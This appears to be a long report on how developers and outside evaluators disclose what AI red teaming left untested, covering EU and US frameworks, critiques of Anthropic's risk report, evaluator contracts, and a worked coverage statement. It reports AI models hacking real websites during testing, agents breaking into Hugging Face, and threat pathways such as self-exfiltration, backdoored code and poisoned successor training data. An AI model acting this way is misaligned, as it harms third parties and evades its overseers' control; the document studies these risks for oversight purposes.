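Readers can allow for an untested threat class only if someone discloses it. European law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to document their adversarial testing, but mainly for regulators. The clearest request to record what was not tested is in a voluntary US framework. Developers therefore mostly decide how much to reveal about gaps in their testing, and they also have a say in what outside evaluators can publish.

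### European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of harm across a whole society) to carry out and document adversarial testing. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) describes the code as voluntary, and the European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that Article 55 covers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

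A company that signs the code first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. According to CSET, the company must then write scenarios showing how each risk could arise and run state-of-the-art evaluations of each risk, which can include red teaming. It puts the results in a Safety and Security Model Report. The law firm BCLP notes that the company must send this report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

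The evaluations therefore follow the company's own list of risks. The code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But a threat class is narrower than a risk. A company could thoroughly test whether people can get help with cyberattacks by typing into a chat window, and never consider someone who poisons the training data to get the same help. Its report would have results under every heading but no mention of the missing scenario, so a regulator would have to notice the gap unaided.

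Two of the code's requirements come closer to covering omissions. The company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which is much like Herley's remedy for unfalsifiable claims. Its tests must also match the capabilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for evidence of such matching in the companies' published evaluations. Its examples included flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cyber tests, and "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds. Five tries may be enough to measure a model's ability, but they poorly simulate a persistent jailbreaker, who may try hundreds of times.

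The code addresses some threats with security measures instead of model evaluations. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, lists background checks on people who could reach unreleased model weights, training on insider threats, and checks for tampering in training data. Signatories must also frequently red-team their network and physical access controls. These measures cover attackers whom a jailbreak exercise would miss, though a check for tampering could easily overlook 250 poisoned documents among millions.

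The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. They may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### Voluntary guidance

NIST, the US standards institute, makes the most direct request in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). It asks organisations to start by measuring their most serious risks and to document those they will not or cannot measure. This covers both threat classes the host chose to skip and those no exercise could simulate. But the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can follow this advice without publishing the document.

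NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) covers ordinary computer security. It is guidance for federal agencies, but others may use it. It includes a template for rules of engagement, in which the testers and the host write down the scope, assumptions and limitations before the test begins. A company that used the template could copy much of the information readers need from it into the final report.

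ISO and the IEC, which produce international technical standards, have started work on a red teaming standard, 42119-7, in their series on testing AI. Companies must follow such standards only if a law or contract requires it.

STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard from 2025, is more specific. Researchers developed it in consultation with 23 experts, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it must explain how each test relates to a real threat, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same questions, and how the developer interpreted the results. With this information, a reader could judge the quality of a test fairly well. But the standard covers the tests a developer ran, so a developer could meet it fully by reporting one good benchmark while leaving several routes to a weapon unexamined.

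*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer and four co-authors, found that exercises differed widely in their purpose, target, setting and reporting. It warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre. The paper also proposed questions for organisers to answer voluntarily before, during and after an exercise, including what risks the exercise may have missed.

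Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, leave disclosure to developers, who "might choose to disclose" the scope, assumptions and criteria of testing. They suggest reporting which versions were tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and some examples that influenced decisions, all of which describe work that took place.

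According to the same paper, staff inside the company usually decide first which areas to test, because they know the model best, and outside experts then refine or broaden the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised subjects such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias mattered more. These priorities are sensible, but people outside the company can't dispute them without knowing which subjects ranked lower.

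Ahmad and colleagues also explain how the version tested limits the results. Testing a model without safeguards can reveal its underlying abilities early on, but the model behaves differently from the eventual product. A pre-release version with every model-level and system-level safeguard may still lack the staff and software that detect abuse and ban accounts. Only the public product has all of these, but users are already exposed to any flaw the team finds in it. A reader who knows which version the team attacked can therefore infer some of the omissions, even if the report doesn't list them.

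### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers events up to 15 July and considers three main threats: AI models that act against their developers' intentions, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The first part includes eight numbered claims, and Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is an unusually explicit claim about completeness. It serves the same purpose as the completeness claim C1 in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case.

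*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, lists the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, such as a model planting backdoors in code, poisoning its successors' training data, copying itself out of the company, or influencing decisions in a major government. Mowshowitz thinks the list is plausible and useful but rejects Claim 7. In his view, Anthropic treats ruling out these eight pathways as ruling out all others. He notes that Anthropic at one point uses Claim 7 to reduce a group of irreversible threats to two pathways, then argues that it would catch both.

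His main objection is statistical. Success against eight listed threats is good evidence about unlisted ones only if the defenders had not prepared for those eight in particular, just as an exam is a fair test only if the students haven't seen the questions. Even with unseen questions, eight is a small number. Suppose that the eight pathways were a random sample of all possible ones and that Anthropic's defences stopped every one. The reasoning behind the rule of three would then give:

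(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 31%

Anthropic could be 95% confident only that its defences fail against at most 31% of pathways. The real list of pathways is not a random sample, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower.

Anthropic could reply that some defences work against pathways nobody has listed. If staff or software checked everything a model did, they might detect a new kind of attack as readily as a familiar one. But Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to the company that the first incident happened in April 2026, and complained that it went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began the relevant review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These incidents happened during testing, which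 may be monitored differently from ordinary use, but they are a strong reason to doubt that Anthropic would have noticed a ninth pathway.

The report also has a section on limitations, with four headings:

- Models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.
- They may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
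- Some misbehaviour that appears only in particular circumstances may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if the first of these limitations turned out to be real. But all four limitations concern threats that Anthropic did consider and may have underestimated.

A separate heading lists threats left out as beyond the section's scope, such as risks from future models. Mowshowitz also notes that the threat model covers only intentional harm, not careless code or honest mistakes. He argues that OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face shows why this matters, because most of the harm was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Readers would need other evidence to judge whether Anthropic's models could cause a similar accident.

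He finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the three main threats, although he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. The EU's code requires signatories to consider cyberattacks, so a company can give the AI Office an assessment of a risk that its best-known public report barely mentions.

One disclosure in the August report shows how red teaming can miss a gap in safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period in which those chats lacked the filters, and Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. A red team could have attacked the filters without success throughout that period and reported its results accurately, but it would have measured only how well the filters work where they are switched on. Finding the gap required someone to check which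 chats had the filters.

The Next Web also reports that Anthropic has changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The February and August verdicts are based on different thresholds, so any comparison between them has to account for the change.

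Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Volunteering such bad news makes the rest of the report more credible. Mowshowitz was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

Readers can only partly check that assumption because the public version is redacted. The Next Web singles out an incident whose details Anthropic removed. Claude, which reviewed the risk assessment for the report, had read those details. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside review of these reports but had not asked for one when this report came out.

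### Comparing what developers and evaluators disclose

METR later examined part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Two weeks afterwards, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on much deeper access and estimates how much AI is speeding up research at the company.

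The table compares these three documents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card and with a planned study of OpenAI's own safety tests, which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The five have different purposes, so a blank area in one isn't necessarily a fault.

| Document | Target | Access and effort | Left out or given less weight | Who can redact |
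|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Models up to 15 July 2026, including the internal-only Model 2 | The company's own staff | Cyberattacks as a main threat, honest mistakes by AI, future models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 system card | GPT-5.6, with a jailbreak test that lacked the full production safeguards | Over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks | Tricks that work for only one task | OpenAI |
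| Jurkovic and colleagues, October review | One section of Anthropic's August report | The internal report and nothing else | The sections on automated research and weapons | Anthropic, which could also veto publication |
| METR, November assessment | The effect of AI on the speed of Anthropic's research | High access to internal evidence | Jailbreaks and outside attackers | Anthropic, for anything not public |
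| Transluce, planned pilot | A handful of OpenAI models, at least one of them internal-only | Six weeks on site, with the models' raw reasoning and selected tests | Published results on internal-only models | OpenAI, by request |

The entry for who can redact the system card comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI told the institute that its system cards contain excerpts of outside testers' reports, either agreed with the testers or written by OpenAI, and that OpenAI has the final say over the content. Readers therefore can't assume that the outside testers chose which of their findings to include.

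OpenAI's 700,000 hours is by far the largest effort in the table, but all of it was spent searching for jailbreaks. Jurkovic and colleagues did much less work, reviewing an argument about threats that no jailbreak search would cover.

### What evaluators are allowed to publish

Outside evaluators could fill many of the gaps that a developer leaves, but they work under contracts, which changed considerably in late 2026.

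Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto publication. Other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish.

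The lack of a veto is an improvement over the terms Jurkovic and colleagues had accepted earlier, which let Anthropic block their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. After its feedback, they made minor changes, mostly to wording, and changed no conclusions.

METR's November assessment had nearly the opposite outcome. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

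Anthropic thus removed nothing when it had more power over the text, and a great deal when it had less. This is probably because evaluators with internal access learn things the company wants to protect, while those who see only a report have few secrets to reveal. Deeper access can make a conclusion better founded but also harder for outsiders to check. The absence of redactions in a report doesn't indicate that the evaluators saw everything.

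OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

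Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. If Transluce wants more access during the six weeks, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it asked for, what it got and how this affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted text. Transluce can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

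The right to report refused requests is especially useful because readers can hold a refusal against a company only if they know about it. Without this right, readers couldn't tell a test that OpenAI prevented from one that Transluce never thought of.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the company's control of them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of the work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

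On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the pledge. Even so, the pilot's terms are better than the ones OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute in 2025. Evaluators could then publish freely about released models they had tested independently, but anything from pre-release red teaming was under a non-disclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval.

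### Reasons for withholding detail

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details about computing power or training. In a risk update in April, it gave similar reasons for its redactions and said it would ask reviewers who saw the full text whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check, though Anthropic still decides what to redact.

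The security argument is strongest for working attacks, because a criminal who reads a jailbreak can use it. Sharing secrets with evaluators also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with employee-like access to a leading AI company is a more attractive target than it used to be.

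Neither reason justifies hiding which threat classes a team didn't test. A sentence such as "we did not examine the software packages" contains no attack or trade secret. It might encourage someone to look at the packages, but attackers compromised LiteLLM without needing a red team report to suggest it. A short delay in disclosure is reasonable if the team skipped a route because the host already knows it is weak and is repairing it. AISI's account of its Zero Energy test disclosed the missing defenders and the accidental head start without giving instructions for an attack.

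The commercial argument is harder to judge. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster competition makes AI more dangerous, this is partly a safety reason. But the redacted evidence concerned how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which the public would need to know to judge whether that research is getting out of control. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be especially valuable in such cases, but only people with the same access can give one.

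For an earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, evaluators read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its February risk report, along with a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers of the public report could not have known whether the redacted passages supplied the missing support, but METR had read them and judged the argument inadequate even with them.

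Access alone doesn't make a finding easy to check. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Another team can repeat a test only if it knows the target, the setup and how the judge scored the answers. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations covers part of this by recommending that reports specify the claim the setup was meant to address.

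Giving the full text to a trusted body is a fair compromise for some readers. The Safety and Security Committee will be able to compare Transluce's public report with the complete one, the AI Office can question a company about its Model Report, and both can act on what they learn. But a hospital choosing between two AI assistants has only the public version and the evaluator's assurance that it omits nothing important.

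OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest restriction to defend. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that testing only the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce will be able to study at least one internal model but will not be able to tell the public how it behaved. Anthropic's August report discussed the abilities and risks of Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, so a developer can evidently publish a good deal about such a model without revealing confidential details.

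## How to write a coverage statement

The coverage statement in a red team report records what the team tested, how hard it tried, what it left out and why. The team can draft much of it from the rules of engagement before the exercise starts. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a shared job in network security, where the host defines the scope, the most important threats and the kind of report it needs. They find less of that commitment in AI red teaming. An early draft also lets readers see later changes by comparing it with the final report, such as a plan to attack in Spanish that the team dropped when it ran out of time.

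### The fields and the mistakes they prevent

Each field should prevent a particular wrong conclusion. The first identifies the system and gives its version, the test dates, the safeguards that were on, and settings such as temperature. Without it, a buyer will probably assume that the team attacked the product on sale. That assumption would be wrong for AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The next field lists the team's access and any help the host gave it, so that readers know which attacker it was imitating. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes separate requirements for imitating different attackers, from persistent groups without state backing to well-funded states. A team imitating a state might get an insider's login, the network access that an unknown software flaw could provide, entry to the building and full knowledge of the system. A team with only a chat window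 and an ordinary account is imitating a customer, so if it finds no problems, that is little evidence that the system could resist a state. If a team succeeded only because the host gave it a password, leaving that out of the report can also make the system look weaker than it is.

The statement should also list the testers' experience, languages and specialist knowledge, because a system that four English-speaking web developers failed to break may still be vulnerable to attackers with other skills or languages. The same agenda calls for teams that combine conventional security expertise with knowledge of AI. The statement should name any skill that the threat model required and the team lacked.

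The effort budget covers hours, money, queries and computing power, but large totals can mislead. Dheekonda and colleagues explain that their demonstration took three hours because it used a limited set of strategies and goals, and that a full assessment takes days. Totals also depend on what the team counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person and no shared information. A team should therefore report its messages, distinct ideas and independent campaigns separately.

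Stating the success criteria stops readers from taking "no successes" to mean "no harm of any kind". This field should also give the exact numbers of attempts and successes, and the judge's error rate. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both attempts and successes. Even exact numbers can be incomplete, as in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

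The testers' instructions belong in the same field. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't.

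The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other differences between the five could explain part of these gaps. But the researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm, and changing the kind shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. A team's instructions may be part of the reason it reports few harms of one kind.

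The stopping rule is the reason testing ended when it did. A team may stop on a date fixed in advance, at its first success, or when it runs out of ideas. If it stopped at its first success, its report of one jailbreak doesn't show that only one exists.

For each difference between the test and live conditions, the team should say whether it probably helped the attackers or the defenders. An attack is easier when no security staff are on duty, for example, and harder when there are no real users to trick. If the team leaves this out, readers can assume whichever answer suits them.

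The statement should also name everyone who could edit, delay or veto the report, and say whether they used that power. Otherwise readers may mistake the host's selection of findings for the testers' own.

The last field lists events that would make the statement outdated, such as a new model version, a newly connected tool, a change to a filter or the publication of a relevant jailbreak. An expiry date alone is not enough, because the developer could replace the model the day after the test.

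### Omitted threat classes

A careful reader can ask the host about any of these fields that is blank, but may not think to ask about an omitted threat class. In *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff observes that people do not notice how much others have left out.

Experts make this mistake too. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of work from 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cars that wouldn't start and to divide them among possible causes, such as the battery, the ignition and "all other problems". Some of the mechanics got a list with three of the main causes missing. All of those cases belonged under "all other problems", but that category grew only half as much as it should have. The effect was much larger for people who weren't mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also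 reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by omissions but still didn't fully adjust for them.

A general phrase such as "other threats were out of scope" is therefore likely to fail even with expert readers. Each omitted class needs its own entry, with four parts:

- a name specific enough for a reader to picture the attack
- the reason for the omission, and whether it was in principle, by rule or by budget
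- any other evidence about the class, or the word "none"
- the conclusion that readers may not draw

Some organisations don't explain why they excluded a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' safety policies partly on whether the company justifies and documents the risks it excludes. One policy scored 0% on this criterion because it gave no reason for excluding several risks, including nuclear risks and manipulation.

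The fourth part is worth including even though it seems to follow from the first. The mechanics also had everything they needed to work out what was missing, and they got only halfway.

A host could still hide a serious omission among forty trivial ones, so the entries should be ordered by how much each class could add to the overall risk, starting with the largest. The final row should cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

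### Rewriting a one-line claim

Suppose that Fernhill, the insurance company whose assistant withstood 600 attempts, plans to publish this sentence: "Tested extensively, no critical issues found." It may be true, but it hides a lot:

- "Tested" leaves out who attacked which version, and that they used only the chat window.
- "Extensively" refers to 600 attempts, which were versions of 20 ideas.
- "No critical issues" could mean that the team found several problems and someone at Fernhill rated them all below critical.
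- "Found" depends on a judge that may have missed a leak.
- Nothing in the sentence hints that the team left out whole threat classes.

With some further invented details, the full statement could begin like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1.4 of the assistant, tested 2–13 November 2026 with all filters on and standard settings |
| Access and leg-ups | Chat window only. Fernhill gave the testers customer logins and the assistant's hidden instructions |
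| Team | Four people with experience of jailbreaking. All speak English and one speaks Spanish. None has worked on insurance fraud |
| Effort | 300 hours and 600 single-message attempts, 60 of them in Spanish, based on 20 ideas. The testers shared notes |
| Success criteria | A response with a correct personal detail about another customer. There were none. The judge, a language model, caught all 30 leaks that the team planted |
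| Stopping rule | A fixed end date. The team still had ideas to try |
| Differences from live use | No staff watched for suspicious accounts, which favoured the testers. The system held only 200 invented customers, which may have favoured the assistant |
| Editing | Fernhill's lawyers could remove confidential text. They removed none |
| Out of date if | Fernhill changes the model, its instructions, its filters or the records it can reach, or someone publishes a jailbreak for the same model |

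A second table covers the threat classes:

| Threat class | Tested? | Other evidence | Readers may not conclude that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages typed into the chat window | Yes | None | The assistant never reveals customers' details. Up to about 0.6% of similar attempts could succeed, or 15% if all versions of an idea tend to fail together |
| Attackers who keep trying for months | No. Fernhill paid for two weeks (budget), and nobody can test future versions (in principle) | None until Fernhill has live records to review | A persistent attacker would also fail |
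| Compromise of the model or its software | No. The model's supplier refused permission (rule) | A June 2026 audit of the supplier's software packages, which did not cover training data | The model has no backdoor |
| Methods that nobody has invented yet | No (in principle) | None | The assistant will resist next year's jailbreaks |

A complete table would also need rows for attacks spread over several messages and for bribed or deceived staff, because the team tested neither.

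### A short version for executives

An executive may read only one paragraph, so the limits have to be in it:

> Four testers spent two weeks trying to make our assistant reveal another customer's details by sending it messages through the chat window. None of their 600 attempts worked, but up to 0.6% of similar attempts could still succeed, or up to 15% on more cautious assumptions. The testing did not cover attackers who keep trying for months, attacks through our staff or suppliers, or methods invented since the test, so it does not show that the assistant is secure against any of these.

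This version leaves out the testers' skills, the judge and the lawyers. Readers will misjudge how strong the result is without those details, but they need the list of omitted classes to understand what it covers. A single line on a slide can still state the main limit: "No success in 600 chat messages; long campaigns, staff, suppliers and new methods untested."

### How strong the wording can be

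The same exercise can support some sentences and not others. This scale runs from the weakest claim to the strongest:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We found no success in these attempts." | A complete log, and a check on the judge |
| "Attempts like these succeed at most 0.6% of the time." | Enough independent attempts, the judge's error rate and a stated confidence level |
| "A skilled team with two weeks would usually fail." | Several independent campaigns, by teams that have shown they can find known weaknesses |
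| "The assistant resists attacks through the chat window." | All of the above, with attacks that adapt over many messages, on the live version, repeated after each update |
| "The overall risk is acceptably low." | Good evidence about every threat class, with an allowance for unlisted ones |
| "The system is secure." | No exercise can provide enough |

Fernhill can use the first sentence. It can use the second only if it adds the 15% figure, because its attempts were not independent.

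Kaur calculates how many attempts a claim about the success rate needs by comparing two possible rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. For these rates, 138 independent attempts without a success halve the odds of 1% over 0.5%, and 458 cut them to a tenth of their starting value. To compare 0.1% with 0.05%, each number is about ten times larger.

If Fernhill's 600 attempts had been independent, they would have cut the odds of a 1% leak rate to about a twentieth of their previous value, but the odds of a 0.1% rate by only a quarter. If Fernhill considers one leak per 1,000 attempts unacceptable, the exercise did little to establish whether leaks are that frequent.

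The third sentence is about whole campaigns. Fernhill's four testers learned from refusals and shared notes, so under Kaur's rule their work counts as one campaign. One failed campaign is compatible, at 95% confidence, with similar campaigns succeeding up to 95% of the time. If the four testers had worked separately, the upper bound would be about 53%.

One campaign can still be strong evidence if the host knows how good the team is. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the team attacks a system with a known weakness. In one of Kaur's examples, a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure to break a system cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If the team also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, its failure cuts the odds only to two thirds. Fernhill could measure how often similar teams break unsafe systems by having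 them attack copies of the assistant with a planted leak. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to measure, as Kaur acknowledges, because it requires systems that Fernhill already knows are acceptable.

### Whether a list of gaps helps attackers

Hosts may worry that listing omitted threat classes will show attackers where to look. Naming a broad class reveals little, but a detail such as "we did not test the brokers' login page" identifies a possible target. Customers can't take precautions against a gap they haven't been told about, so Fernhill could name the broad class in public and keep the details in a version for regulators and large customers.

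The same approach works for the testers' instructions. Feffer and colleagues accept that publishing them word for word can help people misuse a model. They suggest describing the instructions along 13 dimensions instead, such as length, whether they include examples, and the testers' expertise and time limits.

### How readers respond to stated limits

Hosts may also worry that admitting limits will destroy trust. The best evidence on this comes from studies of uncertain numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower.

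Across the experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.03 with the range and 0.21 with the vague sentence. The researchers then tested a range in a live BBC News article, with 1,531 readers across the versions. Readers who saw the range thought the unemployment rate was less certain, but the range had no detectable effect on their trust in the number or in the statisticians.

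In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries. On a seven-point scale, expressing uncertainty as a range lowered trust in a Covid-19 statistic by 0.15 points, and expressing it in a vague sentence lowered trust by 0.26. Only the vague sentence detectably lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, neither format detectably lowered trust in the source. Kerr and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which giving a forecast of deaths as a range lowered trust in scientists.

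On this evidence, Fernhill should write "up to 0.6%" rather than "some risk remains". But these experiments studied doubts about a number, and much of a coverage statement is about missing tests. Kerr and colleagues call doubts about the underlying evidence "indirect" uncertainty, and they did not study it. An untested supply chain usually has no range to report, so disclosing it might reduce trust more than these results suggest. Some of that loss would be appropriate, because a reader who believed the team had tested everything was trusting the result too much. Concealing the gap could reduce trust further, since Fischhoff warns that people caught deliberately omitting something are likely to lose all credibility.

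Readers might also ignore the statement. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial that randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all of whom had published clinical trials, to read a research summary with or without a short limitations section. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected a one-point difference.

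These readers were experts with only moderate confidence in the results, so they may already have allowed for the usual weaknesses. The added sections were also short, typically 27 words, and focused on flaws in the studies, such as small samples, without identifying which conclusions to doubt. A coverage statement does identify them, which might make readers more likely to act on it, but the trial did not test that. Fernhill could run its own trial by giving half of a group of customers the one-line claim and the other half the full statement, then asking both halves whether the team had ruled out a backdoor in the model.

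A host might also treat disclosure as an excuse for poor work, or disclose only the limits that don't embarrass it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a game in which one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many of the recipients were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. Fernhill's customers are in a similar position, since they rarely find out whether a report left something out.

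Agreeing on the list of threat classes before the test would make selective disclosure harder, because readers would notice a missing row or a blank entry. If a class wasn't tested for lack of budget, the host can add what the test would have cost and who decided against it. Fernhill's customers could then question that decision if its reports listed "no budget" as the reason for skipping a $40,000 test three years in a row.
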